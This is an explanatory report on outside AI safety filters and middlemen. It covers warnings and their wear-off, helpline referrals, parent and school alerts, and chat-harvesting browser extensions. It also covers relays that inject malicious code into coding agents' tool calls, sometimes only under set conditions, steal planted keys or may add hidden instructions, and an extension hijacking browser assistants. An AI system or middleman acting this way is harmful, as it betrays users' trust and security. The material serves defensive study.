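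A second AI can make people worse at spotting errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers with one of three aids: the source document, selected passages, or supporting information from a language model. Those helped by the language model were much worse at recognising incorrect answers than the other two groups. They also put more trust in the AI that had written the answers. Middleware that adds AI-written notes to a chatbot's answers could have the same effect, so showing users the original passage would probably be safer.

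But evidence doesn't help much if it takes too long to check. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 731 people, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's work took less effort than doing the task alone. A quoted sentence might therefore reduce overreliance, but a link to a 40-page report probably wouldn't.

Wrong warnings can also do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which a wearable fact-checker helped people tell true information from false without measurably increasing their mental effort. But when the fact-checker made mistakes, it could steer people away from accurate information.

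When most answers are correct, a fact-checker can lead users to reject more correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. A fact-checker that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones would flag 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. If users reject half of the flagged answers, they avoid 20 errors but lose about 48 correct answers. That may be worthwhile for medication doses but not for film recommendations.

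### How warnings lose their effect

The AI Watchdog study took each participant 30 to 40 minutes, and DISARM's participants sent at most ten messages. A family or employer would use a warning tool for months, long enough for people to get used to the warnings and stop paying attention to them.

The best evidence on this comes from computer security rather than AI chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research by Vance and colleagues, who found that people gradually pay less attention to repeated security warnings, though the decline is slower if the warnings' appearance keeps changing. According to Jenkins and colleagues, people are more likely to ignore a warning that interrupts them in the middle of a task than one that appears at a quieter moment. Chatbot warnings often have to appear in the middle of a task, while someone is reading or typing.

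Forcing people to pause can make security warnings more effective. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, designs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. In the AI Watchdog results, a compulsory reply brought no clear benefit, perhaps because people had to reply so often. They did so about 13 times during 28 chatbot messages, far more often than most people face a security warning.

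The 12 people who tried an early version of DISARM rarely used a panel that listed every tactic so far, and most preferred to continue without repeated interruptions. Smith and colleagues therefore designed DISARM to interrupt the user only once and made everything else optional. An outside filter could likewise interrupt only for serious dangers, such as instructions for self-harm, and mark smaller problems with a label that the user can ignore.

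### Referrals to a helpline

The most detailed figures on referrals come from the reThink project, which tried to stop people in Britain from searching Pornhub for child sexual abuse material and to direct them to help. In February 2021, Aylo, which runs Pornhub, began showing a warning to people whose searches contained terms on a list. In March 2022 it added a chatbot from the Internet Watch Foundation. The list contains more than 28,000 terms, according to the foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation*.

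The chatbot gives prewritten answers and points users to Stop It Now, an anonymous service from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child-protection charity. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, assessed the project for the organisations involved and found that only a tiny fraction of the displays led to a request for help:

| Step | Number | Displays for each one |
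|---|---|---|
| Displays of the warning and chatbot | About 2.8 million | – |
| Requests for more information | 1,656 | About 1,700 |
| Clicks through to the Stop It Now website | 490 | About 5,700 |
| Calls to or chats with the helpline | At least 68, from 46 people | About 41,000 |

These rates may understate the chatbot's effect, because one person could trigger the display many times, some of the search terms were ambiguous, and the helpline could count only the callers it had identified as coming from the project. The chatbot accounted for about 20% of new visitors to the charity's landing page. Referrals dropped when Aylo switched the chatbot off in July 2023 and recovered when it came back, which suggests that the chatbot caused them.

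Over time, however, requests for information fell faster than the number of times the chatbot was displayed, possibly because a growing share of displays reached people who had already ignored it. Some users also had frustrating conversations with it. Scanlan and colleagues recommend a version that responds better to what people type and can transfer them directly to a human counsellor. An outside filter for AI chat could likewise offer a live chat with a counsellor instead of only a phone number.

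The warnings may have helped more by deterring searches than by sending people to the helpline. In July 2021, when there was only a warning, 0.101% of searches triggered it. In July 2022, with the chatbot added, the share was 0.080%. In July 2023, with the chatbot switched off, it was 0.088%.

This pattern fits a deterrent effect, but other explanations are possible. The comparison spans two years, and Aylo changed the wording of the warning twice shortly before it switched the chatbot off. In the few weeks of data after the chatbot returned, the share of such searches didn't differ significantly from the share in the original warning-only period. Scanlan and colleagues also had no figures from before the first warning, so they couldn't measure its full effect.

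Scanlan and colleagues also found that almost 82% of the browsing histories with at least one warning contained only one, which they interpret as a sign that people stopped searching for such material. But someone who entered an ambiguous term by chance would probably trigger only one warning anyway.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a similar approach for AI chat, with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. ChatGPT now warns users who try to find abusive material, deletes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours, while specialist support remains available, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The Lucy Faithfull Foundation and other organisations advised OpenAI.

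The change is too recent to show whether the warnings keep working over time. It is also part of the provider's safety layer, and an outside tool can't copy all of it. OpenAI can suspend an account, which locks the person out wherever they log in, but a browser extension can block ChatGPT only in the browser where it runs.

### Alerts to parents and schools

An alert helps a child only if the filter recognises the danger, the parent reads the alert, and the parent's response makes things better. If a filter catches 65% of dangerous conversations, parents read half of the alerts, and half of those lead to a helpful response, alerts help in about one dangerous conversation in six. A better classifier can improve only the share of dangerous conversations that the filter catches.

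ChatGPT's own alerts for parents seem to fail mostly because they aren't triggered. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for children, triggered only two alerts with 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The nonprofit called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. These figures also don't give a miss rate, because some of the prompts may not have called for an alert.

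An outside monitor could alert parents more often, but when harm is rare, most of its alerts are likely to be false alarms. A parent who confronts a teenager over a harmless message may make the teenager less willing to ask for help later.

Schools face the same problem on a larger scale. Securly flagged possible violence, bullying or self-harm about 18 times per district in three months. An average district could review that many flags. But if only one flag in 20 was right, staff would find about one student in real danger and investigate 17 others who were not.

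A false alarm at school can be more serious than one at home, especially if staff question a student or call the police. Human reviewers, like those at Lightspeed Systems, can remove obvious mistakes before anyone contacts the school, but then more people read the conversation. The number of alerts is a poor measure of whether the system protects students. To find out, schools would need to record what staff did after each alert and whether the student got help.

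A company that provides alerts to schools could test them fairly by introducing them to districts in random order. If students in the first districts got help sooner than students in districts still waiting for the alerts, the alerts were probably the reason. The test would also show whether students wrote fewer worrying messages or moved them to their own phones.

### Moving to another service

Filters can push people towards unfiltered services, but this is hard to measure, as the reThink figures show. In about 800,000 of the browsing histories, the user's first action on Pornhub was a search that triggered the warning. These users typically stayed on the site and watched about as many videos as others, but they made 80% fewer searches. Scanlan and colleagues couldn't tell whether they also looked for illegal material on other websites or the dark web.

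With AI chatbots, the effect of such moves depends on how safe the alternative is. Let c be the share of harmful answers that a filter stops, d the share of conversations that move to an unfiltered chatbot, and r how many times as often that chatbot gives harmful answers. Compared with having no filter, the share of harmful answers that remains is:

(1 − d)(1 − c) + dr

Suppose the filter stops 80% of harmful answers and a quarter of conversations move to another chatbot. If the other chatbot is as safe as the original without the filter, the filter prevents 60% of the harm. If the other chatbot gives harmful answers three times as often, the filter prevents only 10%. Once more than about 29% of conversations move to that less safe chatbot, the filter increases total harm.

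Differences between chatbots can be much larger than that. In the *Online Harms AI Audit*, attacks on Google's model succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Anthropic's. The audit tested deliberate attacks rather than ordinary questions, but the gap suggests that a parent should be careful not to drive a child away from a relatively strict chatbot. A warning may be less likely than a block to drive the child away, because the child can still read the answer.

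Smith and colleagues worry that a warning tool like DISARM could become a "protective honeypot" that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They couldn't test this because their study required participants to send at least seven messages. They suggest that future studies should let participants leave at any time. They also suggest that warning tools should give people a clear way out, such as a new conversation, a different chatbot or a source that isn't an AI.

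## Who else gets to read the conversation?

A filter has to read a conversation before it can warn, block or send an alert. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot, "I haven't eaten since Tuesday and my mum doesn't know." The chatbot's provider receives this message with or without a filter. Who else receives it depends mainly on where the filter runs its classifier.

### Three places to check a message

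The first option is to check the message on the teenager's device, so the text never has to leave it. The filter's maker may still receive some of the text, for example in an error report or in an alert sent through its servers to the parent's phone. If the filter keeps a log on the device, anyone who can unlock it may be able to read the log.

Many filters could instead send the message to their maker's server. The connection is encrypted, but the server has to decrypt the text to classify it. The maker can then link the message to a customer account, which in a family product may include the child's name and age. The maker could delete the text after classifying it, but has reasons to keep it, such as investigating mistakes, training a better classifier or showing the parent what triggered an alert. A filter that covers five chatbots also brings together conversations that would otherwise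 be split among their providers.

In the third design, the maker sends the text to a second AI company, whose model assesses it. The maker of AI Parental Control, the little-used Chrome extension, advertises that it analyses pages with OpenAI's technology. If it works as advertised, a teenager's conversation with Anthropic's Claude also goes to OpenAI. The second company may not know which family the text comes from, but messages often include names, schools and illnesses. That company also sets its own rules on how long to keep the text, and the parent usually has no contract with it.

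| Where the check happens | Who can read the text, besides the user and the provider | What they may keep | What a breach could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | Anyone with access to the device's log; the parent, if there is an alert | A local log; alerts on the maker's server | One family's log, or the alerts of all customers |
| On the maker's server | The maker and possibly its hosting company | Messages, verdicts and account details | The stored messages of all customers, with names |
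| At a second AI company | The maker and the second AI company | Copies at both companies, under different rules | Stored messages at either company |

Extensions that use servers can send them far more than the chat. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* describes a study of AI assistants installed as browser extensions. Several sent the contents of web pages to their makers' servers. One, Merlin, sent banking details and health records, and both Merlin and another assistant, Sider, recorded activity in private windows. These assistants aren't safety tools, but a family filter with permission to read every page would have access to the same material.

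### Extensions that took AI chats

The largest known case involves a product that was partly safety middleware. Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension whose maker promises privacy and also advertised an "AI protection" feature. The feature checked prompts for personal data and chatbots' answers for unsafe links, and warned the user when it found either. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that the extension was also copying whole conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and five other chatbots and sending them to its maker.

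The copying began on 9 July 2025 with version 5.5.0, which browsers installed automatically. The extension copied every prompt and answer, along with the time, the conversation's ID and the model's name. It did so even when the VPN was disconnected and the warnings were off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. Koi found the same code in three other extensions from the same publisher, including an ad blocker and a "browser guard". Together, the four had more than 8 million installations in the Chrome and Edge stores. Koi sells software that detects such extensions, so it benefits from alarming findings. However, *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026), an analysis by another security company, G DATA, also found a script in Urban VPN's code that collects AI chats.

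The maker had disclosed some of this. In its privacy policy of 25 June 2025, quoted in The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), it said it collected AI prompts and answers for safe browsing and marketing analytics. It also said it shared raw browsing data with BIScience, an affiliated data broker, which turned the data into commercial insights for business partners. The consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented the collection as part of the protection. People who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw that version of the screen. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News reports any further explanation from the company.

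Google and Microsoft had given seven of the eight store listings a "Featured" badge, which they award to extensions that meet their quality standards. Google removed its badges shortly after Koi's report, and by 18 December the extensions had disappeared from the Chrome store. Koi couldn't tell whether Google or the publisher had withdrawn them. Microsoft said it was investigating, and by 23 December the extensions had disappeared from the Edge store too.

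A similar report in July 2026 concerned Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, a Chrome extension with about 100,000 users that promised to improve their prompts. According to 24 Канал's *Chrome SecondBrain тайно похищает чаты ChatGPT и Copilot* (2026), a researcher who took the code apart found that it sent prompts and answers from nine AI services to the maker's server, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies use for internal work. The extension had no off switch, and it reset the user's consent to "on" each time it started. It encrypted the stolen text, but the maker's servers issued the key, so the maker could read it. The maker had declared on the store page that the extension collected no user data.

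The evidence here is weaker than for Urban VPN. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал relies on an article by the website CyberPress about a single researcher's analysis and reports no response from the maker or from Google.

Other extensions took chats under similar pretexts. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two fake AI assistants, with over 900,000 downloads, that asked permission to collect "anonymous" statistics but sent out full conversations every 30 minutes. Microsoft found activity from such extensions at more than 20,000 organisations. In June 2026, Notebookcheck reported that two working ad blockers, with about 90,000 users between them, also recorded AI chats once the user had agreed to "Enhanced Protection".

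The BragJack research, published in September 2026, concerns a different risk. The security company Forever Security showed that an ordinary extension could take control of AI assistants in five products: Chrome, Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Depending on the product, its test extension could read files on the computer, take screenshots or make the assistant act for the attacker. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes these as demonstrations, so there are no known victims or stolen chats. Google fixed the problem in January 2026 and Microsoft in July. All five makers paid the researchers rewards, but the findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account.

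BragJack makes it riskier to install a filter as an extension. Until recently, a bad extension could mostly read and change web pages. Once the browser contains an assistant that can open files and fill in forms, the extension may be able to misuse those abilities too.

### Why a filter needs the same permissions as a thief

An extension that filters ChatGPT needs permission to read and change the chatbot's page and, if its classifier runs on a server, to send the text there. An extension that steals chats also needs to read the page and send the text to a server. The permissions look the same to the user, and the traffic may look the same too. The two extensions differ in what the company does with the text after receiving it.

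Harmful extensions and safety filters can use the same programming techniques. Urban VPN's extension replaced the browser functions that web pages use to exchange data with their servers. This let it read an answer before the browser displayed it, as a filter must to stop a harmful answer in time. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, points out that harmful extensions share their capabilities with ad blockers, password managers and other legitimate tools. It reported 18 high-risk AI extensions to Google, which removed some and told the owners of others to fix violations.

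Even an honest maker's extension can become unsafe. In 2024, attackers tricked someone at Cyberhaven, a company that sells software to prevent data leaks, into giving them access to its Chrome store account. According to NHI Mgmt Group, they then published a malicious version of its extension, which reached about 400,000 users through automatic updates. A maker can also sell its extension to a new owner, who inherits the permissions users granted.

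Users can limit the damage by choosing a filter that requests access only to chatbot sites. This would keep the filter from reading their bank and email pages, though it wouldn't have protected anyone's chats from Urban VPN. The filter would also miss any chatbot that isn't on its list.

### How inspection proxies can weaken encryption

With an inspection proxy, the browser can check only its own connection to the proxy. It has to rely on the proxy to choose strong encryption for the connection to ChatGPT and to verify that the server belongs to OpenAI. If the proxy doesn't verify the server, an attacker between the proxy and OpenAI can pose as ChatGPT, and the browser will still show the connection as secure.

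The root certificate is another weak point, because whoever has the matching private key can impersonate almost any website to every device that trusts the certificate. In 2015, security researchers discovered that Lenovo had sold laptops with an advertising program called Superfish, which used the same root certificate and private key on every laptop. Anyone who extracted the key from one laptop could use it to attack the others. Superfish's interception software came from a company called Komodia, and some parental-control programs contained it too.

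Durumeric, Ma and colleagues measured how common such problems were in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017). Each browser sets up encrypted connections in a recognisable way. If a visitor's browser identified itself as Firefox but the connection didn't look like Firefox's, some other software had probably intercepted it. They applied this test to connections to three kinds of servers:

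| Connections to | Share intercepted | Share of intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Sites behind Cloudflare, from the United States | 10.9% | 54% |

Some of the interception came from antivirus programs and some from company networks. The study predates TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption standard, and many makers have since updated their products, so the percentages are weak evidence about a proxy on sale today.

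*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2020) tested 13 network devices that companies use to inspect traffic. Four didn't check websites' certificates at all, and three came with certificates generated in advance, which can allow the same attack as Superfish did. Serious mistakes therefore survived in professional products for years after the Lenovo case, but the study didn't measure how often attackers exploited them. The researchers also picked the devices rather than sampling real networks.

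Administrators can reduce these risks by decrypting only connections to AI chatbots. If a proxy doesn't decrypt connections to banks and hospitals, it can't weaken them while it works properly, although a stolen root key would still endanger them. A browser extension avoids the problem because it doesn't alter the encrypted connection. But families and companies that replace a proxy with an extension exchange a risk to their encryption for the risks described above.

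### Employees whose prompts the employer logs

Employees often have no say in whether a filter reads their prompts. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a company laptop to draft a sales letter may later ask it about a lump in their breast or how to report their manager for harassment. If the company's proxy logs prompts, either question can end up in the same log as the sales letter. Cloudflare's proxy can group the messages of one conversation, which helps security staff understand an incident but also shows them more of the employee's private concerns.

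Employers have reason to watch for leaks, because a single prompt can contain a customer database or unreleased source code, and the company may be liable for the loss. But this justifies blocking the prompt much more than keeping it. If the proxy stops a customer list before it leaves the company, the log only needs to record that the proxy blocked personal data, and when. Staff investigating deliberate theft might need the text itself, but they could turn on full logging for one person after a specific suspicion.

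Cloudflare lets customers encrypt logged text with their own key, so that Cloudflare can't read it later. This protects an employer if Cloudflare is breached, but it doesn't protect employees from their employer's administrators, who hold the key.

An employer can also ask staff to agree to monitoring, but someone who needs the job can't easily refuse. Wiretap and data-protection laws set limits that vary by country. A clear notice helps in any case, since an employee who knows about the log can ask a medical question on a personal phone instead. Employees who learn about the log only after an incident may start using their phones for work as well, where the middleware can't protect the company.

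### Teenagers whose messages reach their parents

The case for monitoring teenagers is that some of them tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. A parent who learns that a child hasn't eaten for days can cook a meal, call a doctor or remove dangerous items from the house, none of which a chatbot can do. Parents are also legally and morally responsible for their children in a way that employers aren't for their staff. And the chatbot may be part of the danger, or it may fail to refer users to help, as most of the companion services that Australia's regulator questioned did.

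Privacy matters to teenagers for practical reasons too. A gay teenager may be safer if hostile parents don't find out. When a teenager asks a chatbot what to do about a violent father, an alert could go to the father. No classifier can determine from a single message whether a parent will help, and the filter's maker normally knows only that the parent pays for the filter.

Monitoring could also stop teenagers from asking for help. The best evidence comes from medicine. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) ran a randomised trial with 562 students at Californian high schools, reported in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*. Each student listened to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention confidentiality.

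Of the students who heard either promise, 67% said they would go back to the doctor, compared with 53% of the others. The promise also raised the share willing to talk openly about sex, drugs and mental health from 39% to 46.5%. Fewer students would return to the doctor who mentioned exceptions (62%) than to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality (72%). A filter that alerts parents only in emergencies is similar to the promise with exceptions.

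The students were imagining an appointment, and people don't always do what they say they would. Still, the comparison may understate the effect of monitoring, because a doctor who doesn't mention confidentiality is less off-putting than software that is known to report to parents. In a 2021 survey about school monitoring by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, 58% of students also agreed that they don't share their true thoughts online because of monitoring. But the survey can't show how many of them had needed help or whether they found it elsewhere.

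Whether alerts help more teenagers than they deter depends partly on how much good the chatbot does on its own. Let b be the share of troubled teenagers who get useful help through an unmonitored conversation, for instance because the chatbot persuades them to call a helpline. Let a be the share of the others whom an alert helps, and q the share who stop confiding in the chatbot because of the monitoring. If those who stop get no help elsewhere, monitoring helps more teenagers overall when:

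(1 − q)(b + a(1 − b)) > b

The alert system in the earlier example helps in about one dangerous conversation in six, so a = 1/6. If the chatbot alone helps 10% of teenagers, monitoring is worthwhile as long as it deters fewer than 60% of them. If the chatbot helps 30%, the limit falls to 28%, and if it helps half, to about 14%. In the trial by Ford and colleagues, students who heard no promise of confidentiality were about a fifth less likely to say they would return. If monitoring deterred the same share of teenagers, it would be worthwhile in the first two cases and harmful in the third.

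The calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms and from parents who react badly, which would lower all three limits. It also leaves out teenagers who stop confiding in a chatbot and talk to a friend or a teacher instead, which would raise the limits. If an unmonitored chatbot gives dangerous advice, b could be very small or even negative. The best policy could therefore differ between a strict chatbot that refers users to help and a companion app that doesn't.

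Age also matters. A nine-year-old needs less privacy and is less able to judge a chatbot's advice than a seventeen-year-old, who may move out within a year. Parents could therefore start with full access to the conversations and later switch to emergency alerts only. They could also tell the child what the filter reports. Secret monitoring doesn't deter the child at first, but the first alert that a parent acts on will probably reveal it, and the child may then trust neither the parent nor the next adult who promises to keep something private.

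### How filters could read less

The most effective remedy is to run the classifier on the device. In English, this loses less accuracy than it did two years ago, because guards small enough for a phone, such as HaloGuard 2.0, now match much larger older ones. The loss is greater in other languages. HaloGuard's multilingual version missed far more harmful answers in Hindi than in English, while the performance of some large general models barely changed between languages. A family that speaks Hindi may therefore have to choose between privacy and a reliable filter.

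A filter could also check most messages on the device and send only the doubtful ones to a larger model. In Chen's two-stage system for legal questions, about 5% would have needed the second stage. But the messages that confuse a small model are likely to include ambiguous remarks about self-harm, which are among the most private things a teenager writes.

Users also need a way to check that a filter really works locally. Unit 42 found one extension whose store page advertised "100% local processing" while its code connected to a remote server that could control the browser. A technically skilled tester can watch where a filter sends data and how much, even if the data is encrypted. If a filter advertised as local uploads several kilobytes after every chat message, it may be sending out the conversation. This test is much less useful for a filter that openly uses a server, because it is expected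 to send the text.

Another remedy is to show parents only the messages that trigger an alert, as the parental-control app Helmit does. At the error rates used earlier for Llama Guard 3, a parent would see about 73 of a teenager's 1,500 monthly exchanges. Nearly all of those would be harmless, so the more false alarms a filter raises, the more it invades the teenager's privacy. The filter could instead send only a category, such as "possible eating disorder". That keeps the messages private, but the parent can't recognise a false alarm and may confront a teenager who was only writing a biology essay.

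Short retention limits what a thief can find. If 100,000 children each exchange 50 messages a day with a chatbot, a maker that keeps the text for a year stores about 1.8 billion messages, while one that keeps it for a week stores 35 million. But an intruder who stays in the system unnoticed for six months can still copy six months of conversations as they arrive. If the maker has already passed the text to a second AI company or a data broker, deleting its own copy doesn't remove theirs. Deletion also makes it harder to investigate mistakes, so a maker might keep a small random sample of conversations that families have agreed to share.

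Outside audits could check such promises, but the Urban VPN case shows that a single review isn't enough. Koi concludes that Google's reviewers either overlooked the code that collected chats or didn't object to it. Google may instead have awarded the badge before the July 2025 update added that code. A useful audit would therefore cover one version and expire when a later version changes what the extension collects. The browser stores could enforce this by holding back automatic updates to any extension that reads chatbot pages until someone has compared the new version with the old one.

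An auditor who examines only the extension can't tell what happens on the server. That requires access to the maker's databases, deletion records and contracts with other companies, as well as unannounced return visits. The contracts matter because a company can follow its own privacy policy and still sell the conversations. Urban VPN's maker stated in its policy that it disclosed AI prompts for marketing analytics, so an auditor who only compared its conduct with that policy might have found nothing wrong. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running, could replace some of the need for trust with a technical check.

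## Can a user tell whether the middleman altered the answer?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which password manager to install. The model recommends a well-known program, and a middleman replaces its name with the name of a fake one. The answer still reads naturally, and the browser still shows a secure connection.

A browser can correctly show that a connection is secure even when the middleman has altered the answer. TLS detects tampering on the way to and from the middleman, but not changes made by a relay or an inspection proxy, which decrypts the text before passing it on. Asking the question again doesn't help much, because models often word their answers differently each time and the middleman can alter the new answer too.

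ChatGPT users can compare the answer they saw with the original on OpenAI's server by opening the same conversation on a device without the middleman. This works for browser extensions and inspection proxies, but usually not for relays, because a relay sends the messages through an account the user can't open.

### What commercial relays do to answers

The best measurements are of commercial relays, which people use because they are cheaper than the provider, accept other forms of payment or work in countries the provider doesn't serve. These relays sit between the user and the model, as safety middleware does, but they serve a different purpose. The measurements can therefore show what a middleman can do unnoticed, but not how often the makers of safety filters misbehave.

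In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to each relay in an isolated test environment. They checked whether the relays changed tool calls, which are the model's instructions to other software, such as a command to install a program. They also exposed planted passwords for Amazon's cloud service and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet to the relays, and monitored whether anyone used them.

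| Behaviour | Paid relays, out of 28 | Free relays, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the insertions until certain conditions were met | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud password | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the relays inserted malicious code, and about 4% misused a password or key. With one case among 28 paid relays, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%, so it is hard to tell whether paying for a relay makes it safer. The count of misused passwords is a minimum, because a relay that copied a password without using it would have left no trace.

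The two relays that hid their insertions would have passed a short test. One inserted nothing during the first 50 requests. The other made insertions only when the agent could run commands without a person's approval and was working on certain kinds of software, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that goes through the full paper.

Users may not know how many middlemen there are, because relays often buy access from other relays. Any of them can change a tool call without the others noticing, as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly protected relays as decoys, which soon became part of other people's chains. The decoys handled 440 coding sessions run by strangers, along with 99 of their passwords and keys. If the maker of a safety filter rented its model from a cheap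 reseller, its customers' conversations could pass through the same kind of chain.

A second study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), found no malicious insertions. The researchers tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They requested computer code and setup instructions and screened 3,332 answers for suspicious programs, commands and web addresses. Their software flagged 91 answers, which the researchers read and found harmless.

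Four relays returned tool calls that the requests had forbidden. All 30 calls, 24 of them from one relay, named a dummy tool that did nothing. The provider's own API never returned a forbidden call. The relays may have changed something, the model may have ignored the instruction, or the relay may have made a mistake when converting between formats. None of the four relays did it again when Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

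Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider's API did for identical requests. For one question, the provider counted 36 tokens and two of the relays counted 4,416. Wu and colleagues could check the bill at only one of the five, and that relay had charged for the extra tokens. The relays may have inflated the count, or they may have added long hidden instructions to the user's question. Hidden instructions can be as harmful as an edited answer, because a relay could tell the model to recommend a certain password manager and then pass on the answer unchanged.

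A relay can also pass the question to a cheaper model than the one the user paid for. Wu and colleagues asked 25 test questions five times each and compared the relays' accuracy with the provider's. In the first round, they flagged differences at seven of the ten cheapest relays and two of the other ten. Hidden instructions could also explain such differences, so the test doesn't prove that any relay swapped the model. It can also miss a swap. In a simulation where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers that should have come from GPT-6 Astra, the test detected a difference only 4% of the time.

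### Why one study found insertions and the other didn't

Chance alone could explain the difference. If 2.1% of all relays insert malicious code, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. The 3,332 answers do little to change this, because they came from so few operators. Even if a test of 20 relays finds no insertions, the true share of relays that insert code could be as high as 14%.

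The studies also tested different relays under different conditions. Wu and colleagues chose services with an English website, public prices and payment by card or PayPal. Most relays in the larger study came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. In that study, the relays handled an agent with working tools and passwords worth stealing, whereas Wu and colleagues sent single requests with nothing to steal. A relay that attacks only valuable targets would not have attacked in their test, and they say their result is compatible with the attacks found earlier.

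Neither study tested for subtle changes to ordinary advice, such as a swapped product name, so the results don't show how often that happens. For safety filters on a provider's website, an outside tester could measure it with fairly little work by holding a few hundred conversations through the filter, reopening them on an unfiltered device and listing every difference. A filter that only removed explicit text would not change recommendations for password managers, for example.

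### When attackers get into an honest operator's software

Attackers can also take over an honest operator's relay, much as they took over Cyberhaven's browser extension. LiteLLM is free software that lets a company run its own relay to many AI providers. People have downloaded its packaged version more than 240 million times, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*. It had a series of security failures in 2026:

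- **March:** Attackers published two malicious versions in the public library from which programmers install Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes and searched computers for passwords and keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that its developers used to check their own software. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected.
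- **April:** Attackers began exploiting a flaw in the way LiteLLM checks access keys within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). The flaw could let someone without an account change the relay's database. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 8 May, as the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, records.
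- **June:** CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting another flaw, which let them run commands, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.
- **August:** LiteLLM disclosed that any user with an account on a relay could make it send the company's provider keys to an address of the user's choice. A corrected version was already available.

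These accounts describe stolen keys and access to the relay, not altered answers. But someone who controls a relay can usually alter what passes through it, and users would get no more warning than if the operator had altered it. A safety filter built on such software has the same weaknesses, even if its maker has good intentions.

Checks on the user's side offer limited protection. Fu and colleagues altered models' answers on their way to four coding agents, and none resisted the changes without extra safeguards. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that blocked downloads from unapproved sources. It stopped every simple attack in their benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it stopped no attacks by someone who knew how it worked. Such checks can flag an instruction that looks dangerous, but they can't show whether the model wrote it.

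### A relay that can't change the text

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose a relay called AEGIS that proves to the user that it passes text on unchanged. Only one small program in it handles readable text, and it runs in a secure enclave, where the relay's operator can neither read nor change its data. Billing and account management run outside the enclave and see only encrypted messages and token counts. The process works as follows:

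1. The operator publishes the small program's code, which is 851 lines long, and records the release in a public log.
2. The user, or an expert the user trusts, reads the code and builds the program from it. This produces a fingerprint, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. At the start of each session, software on the user's device asks the enclave for proof of what it is running. The enclave returns a document, signed by the hardware platform, that contains the program's fingerprint, a fresh random number and the identity of the current connection.
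4. The device compares this fingerprint with the expected one. If they differ, it sends nothing.
5. If they match, the device sends the question. The enclave forwards it to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged.

The provider doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the enclave. For a small request, AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds, only 2.0 of which come from the enclave. Starting a session takes another 12 milliseconds. Both delays are very small compared with the second or so that the model typically needs. Very large requests take longer, about 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte message.

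AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack from Liu and colleagues' study, but its guarantee depends on the hardware and on reviewers finding faults in the code. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the program, one AI coding agent found all ten and another found eight. The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and an attacker can sometimes use these to reconstruct part of an answer.

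AEGIS guarantees that nobody edits answers, so a safety filter that needs to edit them can't use AEGIS as it stands. The filter could run inside the enclave, but then the proof would show only which filter handled the text, not whether its edits were good. The code would also be much harder to review. The closest comparable system, which does more than pass text on, has about eight times as much code as AEGIS, and a guard model has billions of parameters that nobody can check by reading.

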